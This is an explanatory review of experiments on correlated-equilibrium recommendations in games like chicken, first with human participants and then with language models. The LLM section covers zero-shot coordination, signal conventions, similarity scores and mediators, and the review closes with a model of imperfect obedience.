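Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to get people to play a correlated equilibrium in a hawk-dove game (also called chicken). Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, give the payoffs. Each player gets 39 if both yield and 3 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 48 and the other gets 9. The device recommended mutual yielding a quarter of the time and each of the two outcomes with a single darer three-eighths of the time. If both players always followed the recommendations,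 each would expect about 31.1, compared with 28.5 from a fair lottery between the two single-darer outcomes.

Participants followed about 80% of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow some of them. When Cason and Sharma paired people with robots that always followed the recommendations, the people played the correlated equilibrium. They might have done so because they did not care how much a robot earned, but they still played it in a control treatment where another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had rejected recommendations because they were unsure what the other player would do, not because they cared about the other player's payoff.

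The payoffs make this explanation plausible. A player who hears "yield" knows that the other has heard "dare" with probability 0.6 and "yield" with probability 0.4. If the other is certain to obey, yielding gives $0.6\times9+0.4\times39=21$ and daring gives $0.6\times3+0.4\times48=21$. The payoffs are equal, so obeying is only just an equilibrium. If the other player disobeys one recommendation in five, yielding gives 22.2 and daring gives 22.8, so a selfish player should dare.

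### Four devices for one game

Duffy and Feltovich tested which devices people will follow. In their version of chicken, players get 7 each if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, where players choose independently, each yields 60% of the time and earns 5.4 on average.

The 192 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds with changing partners and received recommendations in half of the rounds. Each group used one of four devices. The instructions gave the device's probabilities and made clear that following the recommendations was optional, but did not suggest that doing so might raise payoffs.

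| Device | Both yield | Each one-sided outcome | Both dare | Payoff if all obey | Equilibrium? | Followed | Matched by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | yes | 73.3% | 53.1% |
| Nash | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 | yes | 67.2% | 50.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 4.8 | yes | 54.1% | 48.3% |
| Very good | 4/5 | 1/10 | 0 | 6.8 | no | 59.9% | 58.0% |

The last column gives the share of recommendations that players would match if they ignored the device and played the symmetric Nash equilibrium. People clearly followed only the first two devices, which were equilibria and paid more than independent play.

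The "very good" device had the highest payoff, but it gave players a reason to disobey. A player who heard "yield" could be 89% sure that the other had heard the same, so yielding was worth 6.56 and daring was worth 8. People followed this advice to yield about three-quarters of the time at first, but just over half the time in the last five rounds. This is good evidence that they were not simply trying to please the experimenters.

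The "bad" device failed for a different reason. Participants disobeyed it so often that a player told to dare no longer had a reason to obey. If the other player obeys, daring gives 6 and yielding gives 5.67, so the player should dare. But participants followed "dare" only 48% of the time and "yield" 63% of the time. A player told to dare therefore faced a partner who dared about 40% of the time, and at that rate the two actions have the same expected payoff.

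The "good" device's recommendations were still worth following despite a similar level of doubt. Its users ignored more than a quarter of them, but a player told to "yield" still had an expected payoff of about 5.0 from obeying, compared with 4.5 from daring. Consistent with this, following recommendations was associated with higher payoffs under the "good" and "Nash" devices, but following "dare" under the "bad" device was not.

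The gains were small even when people followed the recommendations. Players earned an average of 5.39 per round without recommendations, 5.44 with the "good" device and 5.65 with the "Nash" device. In theory, players should have earned more with the "good" device than with the "Nash" device, but they did not. The differences in average payoff between the four devices were not statistically significant. There were only four groups per device, so even a perfectly consistent result across groups gives a p-value of 0.0625 in the test that Duffy and Feltovich used for how often players followed recommendations.

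### Unequal payoffs

A fair lottery can still give players unequal payoffs. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) studied this with 288 participants in Istanbul in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*. Two players each chose A or B, and both got nothing if they made the same choice. Otherwise, the player who chose A got the larger payoff $M$ and the other got the smaller payoff $n$. The computer recommended A to one player and B to the other, with each assignment equally likely.

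| Payoffs $M$, $n$ | Followed "B" | Followed "A" | Rate of following "A" needed for "B" to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 84.3% | 91.7% | 58.8% |
| 13, 7 | 78.7% | 87.0% | 65.0% |
| 10, 4 | 67.1% | 94.4% | 71.4% |
| 7, 1 | 57.9% | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| 10, 1 | 46.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 13, 1 | 40.7% | 91.7% | 92.9% |

Most people followed the favourable recommendation in every game. They followed the unfavourable one less often when the gap between the payoffs was larger or when they had less to lose by disobeying.

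Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by a dislike of being worse off than the other player. If a player subtracts $\alpha$ for each unit by which the other is ahead, obeying "B" is worth $n-\alpha(M-n)$, and the player prefers that both get nothing when $\alpha$ exceeds $n/(M-n)$. This threshold is 7/3 in the first game and only 1/12 in the last.

Doubt about the other player predicts the same order. Suppose the partner follows "A" with probability $q$. A selfish player who hears "B" expects $qn$ from obeying and $(1-q)M$ from choosing A instead, so obeying pays only if

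$$q>\frac{M}{M+n}.$$

The last column of the table gives this threshold. As it rises from game to game, the share of people who follow "B" falls. In the last two games, partners followed "A" slightly less often than the threshold, so disobeying "B" was the better choice even for a player who cared only about money. The experiment shows that unequal payoffs weaken obedience, but it can't show whether people disobeyed out of resentment or gambled that their partner would disobey. Using Cason and Sharma's obedient robots as partners, with another person receiving the robots' earnings, would separate the two motives.

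In another part of the experiment, one player in each pair decided whether both would get recommendations. That player asked for them 78% of the time, and people followed "B" recommendations more often than when recommendations were automatic. This part always came last, so experience could explain the difference.

### People who design the device

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked people to design the device themselves. The players were robots that followed a recommendation only if it maximised their expected payoff. Participants had five attempts at each of five games. They earned money only if the robots obeyed every recommendation, and the amount rose with the worse-off robot's expected payoff.

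In battle of the sexes, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, 79% of participants found the best device. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, 73% found it. The share was only 37% in the prisoner's dilemma, and 18% and 30% in two versions of chicken.

People had trouble when the robots would not accept the outcome that was best for both players, but not with randomness or correlation. In the prisoner's dilemma, many kept recommending mutual cooperation. In chicken, over 90% found a device that the robots would obey, but they tended to recommend mutual yielding less often than they could have. The mistakes in chicken were safer because a device still works if it produces a lower payoff than it could, but fails if it recommends the best joint outcome too often.

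### Language models with no signal

In August 2026, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 language models in games with no communication, history or shared signal. They told each model that its counterpart was a copy of itself, and asked it for the probability of each action. They scored the combined payoff $a$ as follows:

$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a-N}{O-N}, & a\ge N,\\[6pt]\dfrac{a-N}{N-W}, & a<N.\end{cases}$$

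Here $O$ is the best combined payoff, $W$ is the worst, and $N$ is the lowest combined payoff in any symmetric Nash equilibrium. A score of 1 is the best possible result, and a score of 0 matches that equilibrium.

The two strongest models did well in two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods games and battle of the sexes.

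The smaller open-weight models struggled most when they had to choose different actions, because identical reasoning helped them match but made it harder for them to take different roles. Suppose two copies share a payoff of 2 if they differ and get nothing if they match. Random choices give 1 on average, so $N$ is 1, and copies that always choose the same action score −1. A score below −0.5 means they differ less than a quarter of the time. Several models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games of this kind.

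Models can beat this benchmark without doing better than a Nash equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two models that both choose the stag score 1, and this choice is a Nash equilibrium. In such games, the score shows whether models pick the better equilibrium. It is only in games such as the prisoner's dilemma that a positive score means at least one model sometimes gave up its own best reply.

It is also unclear how the strongest models chose different actions. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, but they say the agents had no player index to break the tie. If the prompt gave those numbers, a rule such as "Player 1 takes A" would be enough for them to choose differently. Numbering the agents solves the one-shot lane game in the same way.

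Results were worse in games between two teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers did not test Gemini or GPT-5.6 in these games because of the cost.

### Incompatible meanings for a light

A signal can also fail because the agents do not agree on what it means. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) studies this with a game for two models, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. The team gets 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can end the game early for a small reward.

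If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability $p$, the expected reward is $10p-10(1-p)$. This exceeds 5 only if $p$ is above 3/4. Two strangers have no reason to prefer "on means cat" to "on means dog", so Alice should remove the wall.

Many of the models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used it to mean "cat", which worked when it played with itself. In one game, GPT-5.2 took the same light to mean "dog", and each model described its own convention as natural. When different models played together, their average scores were well below the guaranteed 5.

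More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, while several larger ones turned on the light regardless of the animal. More reasoning made some models more likely to choose the safe option and others less likely. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. GPT models removed the wall more often when Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", even though the change was irrelevant.

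Telling the models that they were playing with a copy of themselves made coordination worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and always turned the light on in the rest. It behaved as if it and its copy already shared a code, but a light that is always on carries no information about the animal.

Giving every agent a short written statement of general coordination principles solved the problem in this game. Different models then consistently chose the safe option and earned 5. The light is a message from Alice and not a signal from a coordinator, but a coordinator's signal would have the same problem without an agreed meaning.

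### The closest tests of a shared signal

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that gives language models private recommendations from a correlation device. The closest is *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a score for how similar they were to their partner rather than a recommended action.

In the August 2026 study, nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma with scores from 0% to 100%. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Most of these six switched to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

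Some models treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice as they did. Suppose two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the partner makes the same choice with probability $x$ and otherwise defects, cooperating gives $2x$ on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when $x$ is above 50%. If the partner otherwise does the opposite, defecting gives $3-2x$ on average and the threshold rises to 75%.

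Correlated equilibrium rules out cooperation here because a player who considers disobeying assumes that the others' choices will stay the same. But the models that cooperated treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner would do.

The models could not check the score, and some trusted it too readily. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. Gemini and two other models also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

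*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger kind of third party, a mediator that acts for any player who delegates to it. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. With the payoffs above, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 otherwise. Delegating is also safe if the partner defects without delegating, because the mediator then defects too.

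The six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected without a mechanism to help them cooperate. Of the four mechanisms in the study, mediators and contracts that let players pay one another for their actions were the most effective at producing cooperation. Experiments with mediators test whether models will hand over a decision, not whether they will obey a recommendation, because a player who has delegated can no longer disobey.

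### Modelling imperfect obedience

People in these experiments followed recommendations often but not always, whereas the definition of correlated equilibrium requires full obedience. In October 2026, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed a less strict version. Let $\rho$ be the probability of each joint action. For every player $i$, action $a_i$ and alternative $b_i$, the model requires

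$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\rho(a_i,a_{-i})\bigl[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\le\gamma_{i,a_i}.$$

These are the usual obedience constraints, except that the gain from disobeying, weighted by how often the recommendation occurs, can be as large as the slack $\gamma_{i,a_i}$ instead of at most zero. For Duffy and Feltovich's "very good" device, the weighted gain from disobeying "yield" is $0.8\times2-0.1\times3=1.3$, so the device satisfies the looser condition if the slack is at least 1.3.

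Many distributions can satisfy these conditions, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to uniform. With no slack, this distribution is a correlated equilibrium. With enough slack, all combinations of actions become equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues compared their model with *logit quantal response equilibrium*, an older model in which players choose better actions more often but randomise independently. Their model fitted human choices from twelve earlier games much better. It also fitted better overall in games between AI models, for which they collected 201,600 decisions from six versions of GPT-5. The older model fitted better when they paired human and AI choices as independent draws, as it assumes.

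Some of this advantage comes from flexibility. In a game with two players and two actions each, the new model has four adjustable slack values, while the older model has at most two adjustable values. The probabilities of the four outcomes have only three degrees of freedom. The new model also uses only the players' actions, so a close fit does not show that they received a common signal or obeyed one. Experiments such as Duffy and Feltovich's would allow a more direct test because they record each recommendation and the player's response.

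### Obedience, trust and shared meaning

The experiments with people are better evidence about obedience and trust because participants did not have to guess what a signal meant. The experimenters announced the probabilities and named the recommended action. The experiments with language models are more informative about how models predict one another and interpret signals.

Running Duffy and Feltovich's experiment on language models would fill part of this gap. A model that kept obeying the "very good" device would be following instructions against its own payoff, as a model trained to be helpful might. A model that obeyed an equilibrium device only when its partner was certain to obey would resemble Cason and Sharma's participants. Repeated rounds would also show whether models stop following a bad signal, as people did. They might not, since honest models in the stag hunt run by Liu and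 colleagues kept acting on other agents' reports even when most of those agents were corrupted.

A random signal might be more useful to language models than to people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which reports coordination experiments with both, notes that language models struggle to randomise. A coin toss in the prompt could supply the randomness, and sending identical copies opposite recommendations could give them different roles.

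Groups of people and models also need signals that both understand the same way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people in games without communication, where players often rely on whichever option stands out. According to the paper, coordination may fail if different options stand out to models and to people. A recommendation that names the action avoids this problem. *Coordination via correlation* (2016) compares such recommendations with messages that have no prior meaning. Anufriev and colleagues list this difference in message type among the factors that affect whether people follow a device.

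Trained neural agents can learn what a signal means over thousands of rounds with the same partners, as the fishing agents did with a clock, so the signal needs no prior meaning. When they ignore a signal, they do so without doubt or resentment, usually because responding to it earned them nothing while their partners ignored it too. Sampat's networks followed a mediator only after training with a loss designed to make them obey, while Duffy and Feltovich's participants decided for themselves after reading the instructions.

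What trained agents learn may be useless with a new partner. Hayler and colleagues found a similar problem when language models wrote complete strategies as computer code. The strategies worked better when the same program controlled both players than when independently written programs were paired. Agents trained together can avoid this problem by staying together, but language models from different companies need a written convention, much as drivers who have never met rely on the rule that green means go.
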